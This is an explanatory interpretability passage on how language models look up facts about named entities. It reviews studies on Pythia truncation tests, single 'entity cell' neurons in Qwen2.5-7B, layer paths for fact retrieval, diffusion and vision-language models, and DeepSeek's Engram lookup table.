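A table over short strings would give the same output for "Michael Jordan" whatever came before it. Google DeepMind tested how far Pythia behaves this way for tokens in general by running it on passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, and then on only the last 5 or 10 tokens of each passage. The team compared the two runs' residual streams at the final token, after subtracting the average over all tokens.

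With five tokens, the similarity between the two versions fell gradually from layer 0 to about layer 10 and then mostly levelled off. Even with ten tokens, the cosine similarity was usually not close to 1, so the early layers also use some information from further back. Google DeepMind calls this a "soft specialisation" in nearby text.

The current token's own embedding may still make up most of the early vectors, but it does not fully explain their similarity. When the team also ran the model on the current token alone, the match was much worse than with five tokens, even after layer 0. In Pythia, the layer-0 MLP's input comes only from the current token, so the improvement from using five tokens at that depth must come from attention to the tokens just before the current one.

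The averages combine very different results for different kinds of token. After layer 0, with ten tokens of context, the match was very close for word fragments and less common words, notably worse for common words such as "of" and "they", and worse still for punctuation. Google DeepMind suggests that the model has to join word fragments before it can do much else with them, whereas the meaning of a comma or "they" is clear enough for longer-range processing to start at once. Commas may also collect information about the whole clause. Some full stops have very large vectors that serve as a resting place for attention, and cutting the text may change which full stops do this.

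*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* found a similar trend in Llama 3.2-1B.

The 2025 paper estimated how much the vectors at each layer vary as the preceding text gets longer. In shallow layers, this variation stops growing after fewer tokens than in deep layers, as if each layer had its own limited context window.

The early layers are at best an approximate lookup table over the last ten tokens, because an exact one would give a cosine of 1 in the truncation test. The model also can't have a separate entry for every short string. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples, while Pythia 2.8B has only 2.8 billion parameters. The model could have something like entries for common words and names, which would fit the gap between 65% and 9% in the regeneration test, and use more general rules, such as addition,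 for other strings.

The table therefore describes what happens at "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan" better than it describes what happens at the comma after the name. Even at "Jordan", the entry would have to be spread over several layers that also do other work.

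## Single neurons tied to famous entities in Qwen2.5-7B

The Pythia experiments found no single neuron that gives access to all the facts the model stores about an athlete. In April 2026, Yona and colleagues reported neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that seem to do roughly this for famous people, places and films. Pushing one of these neurons the wrong way made the model fail to recall facts about the entity, and activating it in a prompt without the name often restored them. This is the strongest evidence so far that the early stage of factual recall is sparse, meaning that it depends largely on a few identifiable neurons.

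The researchers call these neurons entity cells, alluding to the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to only one person.

### Choosing a neuron by its stability

To find the neuron for Barack Obama, Yona and colleagues ran the model on prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama". They recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name. Some neurons have much larger activations than others on any text, so they standardised each activation $a$ using the neuron's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over 399 generic prompts:

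$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}$$

They then gave each neuron a stability score, which is high if the neuron's activation is both unusual and consistent across the prompts about one entity. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

The neuron with the highest score in the whole model becomes the candidate for that entity. This made-up example has two prompts, so the standard deviation is half the difference between the two values.

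| Neuron | z on "The origin of…" | z on "The role of…" | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| B | 5 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| C | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.1 | 90 |
| D | 3.00 | 3.02 | 3.01 | 0.01 | 906 |

A scores higher than B because its activation is steadier, which is what the score is meant to detect. But D scores highest by a wide margin, although its activation is much weaker than A's, because its two values happen to be almost equal. Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, and they warn that this can make the choice of neuron unstable. The model has about 530,000 MLP neurons, so some are likely to have nearly equal values by chance.

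The score also doesn't compare a neuron's responses across entities. A neuron that responded equally to every US president could rank first for Obama, so only later tests can show that a neuron is specific to one entity.

The researchers applied this method to 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions based on Wikidata. They started with countries, cities and widely known people, then added the most popular remaining entities that had at least two questions. The top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the entities. The exceptions were "Power" (layer 22) and "Saw" (layer 27).

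Yona and colleagues point out that nothing in the architecture forces this result, since they ranked the neurons of all 28 layers together. The score probably contributes to it, though, because dividing by the variation between prompts favours neurons that respond similarly whatever words come before the name, and early layers tend to depend more on nearby text than later ones do. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same score selected neurons from a broader and deeper range of layers in four models from other families.

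### What happens when the neuron is suppressed

The neuron for Obama is number 10941 in layer 2. Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors from 1 down to −3 and measured how well the model recalled facts about him. On their scale, 1 is the normal result and 0 is the result when an unfamiliar name replaces Obama's. At a factor of −3, recall about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump, the control, stayed at 0.996. The model could still continue the prompt fluently.

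Across all 200 entities, 131 neurons passed an automated version of this test. A neuron could pass only if suppressing it caused a substantial loss for its own entity without disrupting the model in general. The result also depended partly on whether the neuron was in an early layer, so the 131 are not independent evidence about which layers contain such neurons.

Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons are necessary for recall. But a factor of −3 makes a neuron write the opposite of its usual output at three times the strength, which is a stronger change than removing it. Suppose that five neurons each add one unit to a direction that means "is Obama", for a total of 5. Removing one leaves 4, which may be enough for recall. Multiplying its activation by −3 leaves 4 − 3 = 1, so a neuron that supplies a fifth of the signal can cancel most of it. The test shows that the neuron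 has a strong and specific effect on recall, but the result at a factor of 0 would show whether the model needs it.

Other recent work gives reasons to expect such redundancy. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for small groups of neurons that work together in Llama-3.1-8B. One group of six neurons makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. When the researchers switched off nearly all the other neurons in the same six layers, removing any one member of the group barely changed the model's predictions, while removing the whole group changed them drastically. In another group, which copies names and other items from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron was enough to do severe damage, so redundancy varies a lot between groups.

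Redundancy seems to be common for facts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. This needn't conflict with the result for Obama, since reversing and tripling one neuron's output can have the same effect as removing several neurons.

### Injecting the neuron without the name

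The second test asks whether one neuron can stand in for the name. The researchers replaced the name in each question with a placeholder, so that the model read "Who is the spouse of X?" At the position of X, they inserted an average over many entities, which gives the model something like a generic famous entity. They then set the chosen neuron to

$$m + \alpha\,(v - m)$$

where $m$ is the neuron's value in that average, $v$ is its value for the real name, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

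With the real names, the model answered 109 of 262 questions about the 131 entities correctly by this standard. With the placeholder, the results on those 109 questions were as follows.

| What the researchers put at X | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Average entity only | 1.8% |
| Average entity, with another entity's neuron | 1.8% |
| Average entity, with the right neuron | 63.3% |

More neurons hardly helped. Of the 79 entities behind these questions, 41 passed with one neuron and 42 with a larger set.

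For each entity, the researchers tried nine strengths $\alpha$ from 1 to 200 and kept the best, which they acknowledge may inflate the result. But luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If each strength were an independent attempt with a 1.8% chance of success, at least one of the nine would succeed about 15% of the time, far below 63.3%.

The larger values of $\alpha$ raise a different problem. At $\alpha = 1$, the neuron has the value it would have for the real name, while at 200 it is 200 times as far from its average as it normally gets on that name. Success at that strength shows that the neuron's output steers the model towards the right entity, but not that the neuron is enough to do so at its ordinary strength. Yona and colleagues call a test with one fixed strength an important next step. They also caution that checking only the first token may count a neuron as successful when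 it merely makes related words more likely.

The average entity matters too. The vector at X already resembles that of a famous entity, so the neuron only has to move it toward the representation of Obama.

### A word or an entity?

Many of the 200 names don't require the model to combine tokens the way "Michael Jordan" does. "Paris", for example, may be a single token, and its embedding could already identify the city before any MLP layer processes it. Of the 130 people and places in the table that Yona and colleagues published, 79 have one-word names. The following counts cover the neurons that passed the suppression test.

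| | One-word names | Longer names |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11 of 16 | 15 of 32 |
| Places | 45 of 63 | 11 of 19 |
| Total | 56 of 79 (71%) | 26 of 51 (51%) |

One-word names passed more often, perhaps partly because they belong to better-known entities. A single word can also be several tokens, as "Vajiralongkorn", the king of Thailand, presumably is. Half of the longer names passed too, so the finding isn't limited to cases where one token is enough.

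The table also shows that Madrid shares its top neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Troy with Helen of Troy, and Japan with the Empire of Japan. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers read the activations at the end of the name. We would expect these pairs to share neurons if the neurons tracked only the last word.

The neuron shared by Troy and Helen passed the suppression test for the city but not for Helen. The model apparently uses this neuron to retrieve facts about Troy but gets its facts about Helen some other way. Helen's stability score therefore reflects a neuron that responds consistently to her name but doesn't identify her.

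However, tests with different forms of a name suggest that at least some neurons track more than a particular token or string of letters. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron. "FBI" and the bureau's full name, which share no words, also shared a top neuron, as did the versions of "Paris" in several languages and scripts.

These two sets of results are consistent if some neurons track what the last word refers to. A neuron for the city of Madrid would respond to the city's name in any language, and also at the end of "Atlético de Madrid", which mentions the city. That neuron therefore can't be what distinguishes the club from the city.

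Other entries suggest that the model does have neurons for whole names. Mexico and New Mexico end in the same word but have different top neurons, in layers 1 and 4. Of the two, only New Mexico's passed the suppression test. The neurons for Will Smith and Michael Jackson also passed, and their surnames are too common to identify them alone.

Researchers could settle this with the four-name test for an AND from the Pythia work. A neuron for Will Smith should be active on "Will Smith" but not on "Adam Smith" or "Will Ferrell". Obama is a poor test case because a detector for his rare surname would work nearly as well as one for his full name. Trump is an easy control for Obama because their names have nothing in common, and Michelle Obama would be a harder one.

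Prompts about one entity also can't reveal what else a neuron responds to. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that most neurons have short, accurate descriptions, but one of their examples is a "Colorado" neuron with a rare second mode for "Tornado". Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of a Llama model that adds the word "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. This late neuron helps produce an answer, so it isn't a counterexample to entity cells, but it shows how a neuron can look specific to one entity when it is tied to a word.

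### Weaker results in other models

Yona and colleagues ran the same tests on six more models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the original model trained further to follow instructions, has the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. This shows the neurons survive such training, but it isn't an independent replication, because the two models started from the same weights.

In Qwen3-8B, from the same family, the top neurons are again mostly in early layers, but only 42 entities passed both the suppression filter and the check that the model could answer questions about them. The Obama and Trump test gave noisy results in this model, so the researchers also tried London and Paris, which separated more cleanly.

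The table below compares Qwen2.5-7B with the four models from other families. To pass the injection test here, the neurons had to restore at least 30% of the probability the model assigns to the answer when the name is present, and clearly beat both controls. The researchers tested each model on the same 200 entities and could inject up to five neurons.

| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed injection |
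|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

A small set of neurons can replace the name for 37.5% of the entities in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 2.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In OLMo-7B, the best of the other four models, suppressing the target's neuron also harmed recall about the control. Different forms of a name led to exactly the same neuron only 30–50% of the time in these four models.

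Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may be responsible. Alternatively, the other models may identify entities with small groups of neurons, and ranking neurons individually doesn't show which ones belong together. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found small sets of neurons that carry out steps such as mapping a city to its state, and changed a model's answers by steering them. Shilov and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B, where entity cells mostly failed the injection test, but they looked only at the last position of each prompt and would have missed most of what happens at a name in the middle of the prompt.

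### Can this be squared with Pythia?

Yona and colleagues describe entity cells as access points to facts spread over many other components. They don't claim that one neuron stores all the model's information about Obama. In their account, the neuron's output identifies Obama as the entity the text is about, which makes those facts available. The output works like a hash that later layers can look up.

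The injection test fits this account but doesn't establish it. A neuron writes along the same fixed vector whatever the question, and that vector could encode only "is Obama", or it could also encode "born in Hawaii" and "married to Michelle". Either kind of vector would let the model answer questions about Obama. To distinguish them, researchers could inject the neuron and then ablate the MLP layers that follow. If the neuron only supplies a label, the model should no longer be able to recall the facts.

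This division of labour would partly resolve the apparent conflict with the Pythia results. A neuron that identifies the athlete could be upstream of the many neurons that compute the sport in Google DeepMind's study. This would also help explain why most of the AND signal at the sport readout came from earlier layers than the neurons that delivered it.

The two studies also looked at different kinds of entities. Layers 0 to 5 of Qwen2.5-7B have about 114,000 neurons, so a few thousand very famous entities could each have their own neuron, but hardly every person the model stores facts about. Many of the Pythia athletes are far less famous than Paris or Obama, and Yona and colleagues found that their method works better for popular entities.

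But fame can't be the whole explanation, because Michael Jordan is as famous as most of the people on the Qwen list, and Google DeepMind's nine-fact test showed no sign of a neuron that mattered for everything about him.

The test may have missed a neuron of this kind for two reasons. Mean ablation removes the neuron's usual contribution, whereas changing the scaling factor from 1 to −3, as in the Qwen experiment, changes that contribution by four times as much. An effect that is obvious in Qwen might therefore be lost in the noise in Pythia. The nine-fact test also covered only layers 2 to 6, whereas many of the Qwen neurons are in layers 0 and 1. This omission matters less than it seems, because the input to Pythia's layer 0 MLP comes from only one token, so that MLP can't recognise a full name.

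The other explanation is that the models really differ. Pythia 2.8B is smaller and was trained on far less text, so it may never have developed neurons for individual people. This explanation is plausible because Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are about as large as Qwen2.5-7B and still mostly lack neurons that can replace a name, so Qwen2.5-7B might be the unusual case.

For most of the 200 entities, the evidence also covers only two questions, which is too few to show that a neuron gives access to an entity rather than to a couple of facts about it. Repeating the nine-fact test on Qwen would address this. Researchers could also use the stability score to search all of Pythia's layers for a Michael Jordan neuron, then suppress it with the same factor of −3. If recall of all nine facts fell together, Pythia would have an access point that single-neuron ablation had missed. If not, identity in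 Pythia is probably as spread out as the facts. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) traces how individual facts reach the entity's representation, and its title suggests that the steps after any access point are much less compact.

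## How one fact's lookup is spread across layers in newer models

The neurons that Yona and colleagues found for famous names may signal to the rest of Qwen2.5-7B who a text is about, but they don't show how much more processing a name needs before the model can state a particular fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg measured this in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, using Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each model, they took 2,000 prompts from CounterFact, a standard collection of factual prompts, keeping only those with a one-token answer that the model got right. They then searched for a small set of layers sufficient to turn a name's embeddings into a state from which the model can answer.

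### Freezing a name and skipping layers

The researchers treat each layer's attention and MLP as a single unit and number the layers from 0. Their main example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German".

The first operation, "lock", copies the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after some layer into every later layer at the same positions, so the name gets no further processing. The other tokens are processed as usual and can still attend to the frozen vectors. The endpoint is the earliest layer at which the name can be locked and the model still answers "German". In this example, it is layer 9.

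The second operation, "isolate", tests which layers before the endpoint the model needs. It uses another prompt of the same form, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which the model completes with "English". To test a path through layers 4 and 8, the researchers send the embeddings of "Angela Merkel" straight into layer 4 and the output of layer 4 straight into layer 8. In the skipped layers, they put the vectors from the Bill Gates prompt at the name's positions, so a later token that attends to the name there gets information about Bill Gates. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers for this fact.

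Testing every combination of layers would take too long, so the search is greedy. It starts from the embeddings, makes the longest jump that preserves the answer, and repeats this from the new layer. For Merkel, a jump into layer 5 makes the model answer "English", while a jump into layer 4 still gives "German", so the search adds layer 4 to the path and then jumps to layer 8. The search ends when it reaches the endpoint, or earlier if locking the latest output already gives the right answer. The researchers call the result a minimal path, meaning no layer on it can be left out, though a shorter path through other layers may exist.

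### How many layers a fact needs

The path lengths in the paper count the embeddings as a step. The table below leaves that step out.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average endpoint | layer 4.6 | layer 8.0 |
| Average number of layers on the path | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average endpoint of the alternative path | layer 13.9 | layer 18.1 |
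| Average number of layers on the alternative path | 8.5 | 9.5 |

The endpoints are close to MLP layers 2 to 6, the range Google DeepMind found for athletes in Pythia 2.8B, although for some facts they are as late as layer 15 or 20. Later tokens keep processing what they read from the frozen name and might complete the lookup themselves, so an endpoint at layer 4 doesn't mean a linear probe could read "German" there.

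A "hash, then lookup" mechanism needs at least two layers, one to build the hash and another to match it. Nearly all the paths contain more than one layer, which fits this mechanism and is evidence against a single-layer lookup. But it doesn't show that the layers have different functions. Suppose five layers each add one unit towards "German", and the model answers "German" once the total reaches three. The search would then report a path of three layers, none of which can be left out, even though no layer uses another's output. Any three of the five layers would be enough, so the search would also find skipped layers and alternative paths.

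"Non-contiguous" describes Qwen's paths better than Llama's. On average, a Llama path uses 4.9 of the 5.6 layers up to and including its endpoint, and two thirds of Llama paths use all of them. Qwen paths skip an average of 2 layers out of 9.

Skipping layers poses a problem for a strict order in which some layers hash every name and later layers look it up. If layers 0 to 3 built a hash that layer 4 had learned to match, skipping layer 2 would change the hash, and the match might fail. It could still succeed if layer 2 adds little for that name, or if the match tolerates some distortion. Skipping a layer removes only what that layer adds to the residual stream and whatever later layers would have computed from it.

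Attention might partly explain why the two models differ. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared models from several families, using 100 facts for each. In GPT-2 XL and a small Llama model, early MLP layers contributed most at the last token of the name. In two 1.5-billion-parameter models based on Qwen, early attention contributed more, though the evidence is mixed. Restoring attention outputs and zeroing five layers at a time both supported this result, but cutting off individual modules did not. Hochman and colleagues patched whole layers, so their paths don't show whether a fact needed a layer's attention or its MLP.

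### Are the backup paths real?

To find alternative paths, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search but let it continue past the original endpoint. An alternative path only has to differ from the first one, so the two may share layers. But on average, the alternatives go much deeper and skip far more layers, about 6.5 of the first 15 in Llama.

If only particular early layers could hash a name, paths that bypass many of them should fail. Other layers could perhaps hash it instead, but later layers would then have to work with a hash built in an unusual way. This seems possible for some prompts. When the researchers joined the beginning of a primary path to the end of the alternative path for the same fact, at least one such hybrid worked for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. The results look more like overlapping contributions than two stages with fixed positions.

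There are probably more working paths than the search found, because a greedy search tries only a few combinations and the researchers ran it with only two depth limits. Hochman and colleagues caution that the deeper paths may be remnants of training that play no part in a normal run. The model usually answers correctly even when the name gets no processing after the first few layers, which supports this caution.

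The method also affects where the backup paths appear. In a control experiment, the researchers removed the Bill Gates vectors and held the name's own vectors constant across skipped layers. The average number of layers on a path hardly changed, but the backup paths ended later, on average at layer 17.7 instead of 13.9 in Llama and at 20.9 instead of 18.1 in Qwen. The number of layers used for a fact therefore seems more stable than their depth.

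Ahmad and colleagues found that attention heads can also oppose the main signal without any ablation. All seven heads that followed their proposed rule did so in the normal run. The alternative paths instead produce the right answer, but the evidence for them comes only from altered runs.

### Is the final vector enough on its own?

In its simplest form, a multi-token embedding is self-contained, so later parts of the model can read the fact from one vector, however the model produced it. Hochman and colleagues tested something close to this by keeping only the name's final state (the vectors at all of its tokens at the endpoint) and replacing the vectors in all earlier layers with another entity's. The table shows this test and three variants for the primary paths.

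| What the model receives at the name | Wrong answers, Llama | Wrong answers, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Final state after the endpoint, another entity before it | 44.5% | 56.1% |
| Final state after the endpoint and in the path layers, another entity elsewhere | 34.5% | 53.2% |
| Final state in every layer | 37.0% | 62.7% |
| Normal path up to the endpoint, another entity after it | 99.5% | 99.4% |

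The final state is almost always necessary (last row), but it is enough for only about half of the facts (first row).

The failures in the first row may occur because later tokens need something they normally read from the name in the early layers, or because the other entity's vectors mislead them. The third row helps a little to distinguish these explanations, since no other entity is present there. Failures fall only from 44.5% to 37.0% in Llama and rise in Qwen, so misleading information is probably not the main cause. The comparison is imperfect, though, because early attention heads may not be able to use vectors from a later layer.

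A more direct test supports the same conclusion. For each layer on a path, the researchers let the name continue normally but gave later tokens another entity to read in that layer. In 50.1% of Llama's primary paths and 63.8% of Qwen's, the answer depended on at least one path layer passing the right information to later tokens. About 15% of all paths needed this at layer 0, which surprised the researchers. Layer 0 receives only the embeddings of separate tokens, so later positions can't read a fact about Angela Merkel there. They must read something simpler, such as the token "Merkel", and do some of the combining or lookup themselves.

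Even where the final state is enough, it may not be a general embedding of the person. In most CounterFact prompts, the relation comes before the name, so the vectors at "Angela Merkel" can already contain "mother tongue". Google DeepMind's test on names alone in Pythia is better evidence that a model looks up a fact without being asked for it. Hochman and colleagues compared the two word orders, but they had few prompts with the name first and found no strong trend.

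They also looked for a stage at which the model has identified the entity. They took the vector at the name's last token from each layer on a path, inserted it into a prompt that lists other entities with short descriptions, and checked whether the model wrote out the full name. It did so for at least one layer on only 12.9% of the primary paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. The models can therefore usually retrieve a fact without first forming a vector that this method can turn back into a name.

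This result is still consistent with hashing, because a hash only has to differ from other hashes. A lookup layer can match it even if nothing in the model can convert it back into "Angela Merkel". The low rates may also be due to the method, since Hochman and colleagues used a fixed prompt and only the layers on each path. Morand and colleagues recovered far more names with a trained instruction vector.

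### A diffusion model needs the early block as a whole

Diffusion language models fill in masked positions over several steps instead of writing from left to right, and each position can use the whole text, including later words. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced factual recall in one such model, LLaDA-8B. They masked both the subject of a fact and the answer, then restored parts of the original computation at the subject's tokens. They scored each restoration on a scale where 0 means it does not help and 1 means it brings the answer's probability back to normal.

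| What the researchers restored | Score |
|---|---|
| Any single MLP layer | about 0.03 at most |
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.238 |
| MLP layers 1 to 8 | 0.781 |
| Attention in layer 0 and MLP layers 1 to 8 | 0.943 |

Eight MLP layers together score 0.781, though each scores at most 0.03 individually. If their effects were independent and additive in probability, the total would be at most 0.24. This could mean that the layers build on one another, as they would if some hashed the name and others matched the hash.

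But it could also result from measuring probabilities instead of log-odds. Suppose the answer's log-odds start at −5 and each of eight layers adds 1, without using the others' output. Restoring one layer raises the probability from 0.7% to 1.8%, while restoring all eight raises it to 95%. The tracing therefore shows that no single MLP layer holds the fact in a form that is enough by itself, but not that the layers work in sequence. Repeating the measurement in log-odds would help distinguish the two explanations.

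A second peak appeared in layers 18 to 25, but these layers seem mainly to carry the result onwards. Restoring the early layers gave a score of 0.946, which fell to 0.019 when the researchers held the later layers at their corrupted values. Restoring the later layers worked equally well with or without the early ones blocked. A second diffusion model, Dream-7B, showed a similar overall pattern.

Layer 0 has an unusual role in LLaDA. Its attention kept 84% of its effect when the researchers let the subject's tokens attend only to the words of the relation, but 21% when they let those tokens attend only to one another. So in these prompts, the early MLP layers receive a mixture of the name and the relation, which is further from a self-contained embedding than anything in the Pythia results. An ordinary left-to-right model can form such a mixture only if the relation comes before the name.

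Recall does seem to happen in similar places in diffusion models and ordinary ones. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced diffusion models alongside ordinary ones of the same size and depth. Both kinds relied most on early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring one MLP layer did little in either kind, so the researchers restored ten at a time. The peak effect was lower in the diffusion models, even for facts that both models in a pair were equally confident about. In Dream-7B, which started from Qwen2.5-7B's weights, the peak was 41–72% of Qwen's. Diffusion models thus seem to spread recall more widely, so results from LLaDA probably make recall look more spread out than it is in ordinary models.

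Yao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TimeROME-DLM*, found the strongest effects in LLaDA somewhat later, at layers 8 to 19. These effects were in the residual stream as a whole, and those for individual MLP and attention outputs were much smaller. Their trace covers only eight facts and follows the model over several steps of filling in text, so it is weak evidence against the earlier range.

### Recognising an entity too late

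Fact lookup can also be tested in models that accept images. Many of these models attach an image encoder to a language model, so the same early MLP layers can receive either a name or a picture. If these layers look up facts only once they have a suitable representation of the entity, a model that needs more layers to recognise the entity in a picture should recall less about it.

*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 vision-language models on questions about entities shown in images and on text-only versions of the same questions. It counted only images in which the model had identified the entity correctly. Eleven of the 14 models still recalled fewer facts from the image than from the name. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, fell from 30% with the name to 19% with the image, while Gemma-3-12B stayed at 40%. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*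 (2025) also reports a gap across models of different designs and sizes.

The researchers examined three LLaVA models with large losses. The early MLP and attention layers at the name mattered for recall in the underlying text models, but the corresponding layers at the image did not matter in the LLaVA models. Linear probes for what the picture showed did poorly in the early layers of the LLaVA models and improved sharply in the middle-to-late layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or nothing, the probes already did well in the early layers. But the researchers trained the probes on the question tokens, so a late rise could also mean that the model recognises the entity at the image tokens and passes this information to the question tokens late.

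Venhoff and colleagues tested the cause on 100 questions per LLaVA model, all of which the text model answered correctly and the vision model got wrong. They recorded the text model's early MLP outputs at the entity's name and inserted them into the same layers of the vision model.

| Intervention | Share of wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|
| Early MLP outputs from the text model, at a chosen position | 35% |
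| The same outputs, at a random position | 16% |
| The vision model's own later image vectors, copied into earlier layers | 13% |

The early MLP outputs therefore contain much of what the vision models lack. About two thirds of the errors remained, so timing may not be the whole explanation. The 35% is also somewhat favourable to the method, because the researchers inserted the outputs where they estimated it would most favour the text model's answer, and reported the best-performing range of layers. The random position shows how well the outputs work without any selection, but it only partly controls for the choice of insertion point.

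The third row tests timing more directly, because the early layers receive a picture that the model has already processed further. It recovers less than the text model's outputs do, perhaps because the processed image vectors still differ from those of a name. Letting the model write a short description and some background before answering helped more in some cases. It raised LLaVA-1.5-13B from 28% to 37% but made LLaVA-1.5-7B slightly worse. The 13B gain is what one would expect if the early layers can look up the entity once it is named in text.

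Later work suggests that "too late" depends on the task. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave vision-language models a false statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked about the entity by name or by picture. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B still gave its stored answer in 2% of cases when the building was named and 83% when it was pictured. The gap varied greatly between models and kinds of fact, and was small or absent in Gemma-3-27B.

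Paraselli and colleagues then ablated the MLP layers five at a time. For pictures, removing early-to-middle layers made the models much more likely to accept the false statement, so these layers look up facts from images in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The same ablation had much less effect for names. When the researchers blocked attention from the name to the false statement, the stored answer became more likely again, and this change depended largely on the MLP layers at the name. They propose that the models identify a name early enough to detect the conflict and suppress the lookup, but identify a picture too late to do so.

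In these newer models, what the early MLP layers add at a name can depend on the preceding text when that text conflicts with the stored fact. Google DeepMind's result on bare names may therefore not extend to such cases, because the full prompt in that test did not contradict what the model had stored.

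## Language models with a built-in hash table for token sequences

If early layers use much of their computation to recognise short, fixed strings of tokens, a designer could give the model a table for that job and see what changes. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek published such a design, called Engram, in January 2026. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that transformers have no built-in lookup mechanism and so use several layers to rebuild phrases that never change. In their example, "Diana, Princess of Wales", an ordinary model's vector at "Wales" first represents the country, then the title, and only at about the sixth layer Diana herself.

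### One lookup, step by step

Engram first gives the same ID to tokens that differ only in form, such as "Apple" and "apple" with a space in front. This shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%.

At each position, Engram then takes the last two IDs as a pair and the last three as a triple. Each hash function turns a pair or triple into a row number by multiplying the IDs by constants, combining the products and taking a remainder. Eight hash functions handle pairs and eight handle triples, each with its own table, so Engram retrieves 16 rows at each position. It joins these end to end into one vector $e$.

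Two learned matrices turn $e$ into a key $k$ and a value $v$. The key determines how much of the value enters the model:

$$\alpha = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\hat{h} \cdot \hat{k}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = \alpha\, v$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the current residual stream and $\hat{k}$ is the key, both rescaled to a standard length. Their dimension is $d$. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so $\alpha$ works as a gate. A short convolution then mixes in outputs from a few earlier positions, and Engram adds the result to the residual stream. The main model has 30 layers and uses Engram at the second and fifteenth.

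A toy version shows what the hash functions and the gate are for. Suppose the token IDs are michael = 1, tim = 2, jordan = 3, duncan = 4, of = 6 and course = 7. Table A has seven rows, and table B has five. For a pair of IDs $(a, b)$, the row number in table A is the remainder when $3a + 5b$ is divided by 7, and the row number in table B is the remainder when $2a + b$ is divided by 5.

| Phrase | Row in table A | Row in table B |
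|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 4 | 0 |
| Tim Duncan | 5 | 3 |
| Michael Duncan | 2 | 1 |
| Tim Jordan | 0 | 2 |
| of course | 4 | 4 |

Suppose each row stores a single number, the amount it adds to "plays basketball". Training can give the two real players a 1 and the two swapped names a 0, because all four have different rows. The table thus computes in one step the AND that a sum of token vectors can't.

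"Michael Jordan" and "of course" collide in row 4 of table A. If the model had only that table and the two phrases were equally common, the best value for the row would be 0.5. With table B added, row 4 of table A can keep its 0.5 while table B stores 0.5 for "Michael Jordan" and −0.5 for "of course", which gives the correct totals of 1 and 0.

A phrase that shares both rows with "Michael Jordan" would still retrieve the 1 stored for him. The gate can reduce this error if the surrounding text doesn't fit a basketball player. If the real name scores 3 and the other phrase scores −3, the gate lets through 95% of the value for the name and 5% for the other phrase. But the gate multiplies the whole retrieved vector by one number, so it can't remove one bad row and keep the rest.

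The gate also has to learn when to close. Without learned scaling factors, two unrelated vectors typically score about 1 or −1, which leaves the gate partly open, at a value between 0.27 and 0.73.

### Comparison at equal size and compute

Cheng and colleagues tested Engram in mixture-of-experts models, where each MLP layer is split into many smaller MLPs, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. The main comparison is between a model with Engram and one without. Both have 26.7 billion parameters, use 3.8 billion of them per token and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. To make room for Engram's table of 5.7 billion parameters, they cut the number of experts to choose from in each layer from 72 to 55. A third model has a larger table and 39.5 billion parameters in total.

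| Benchmark | No table | Table, same size | Larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
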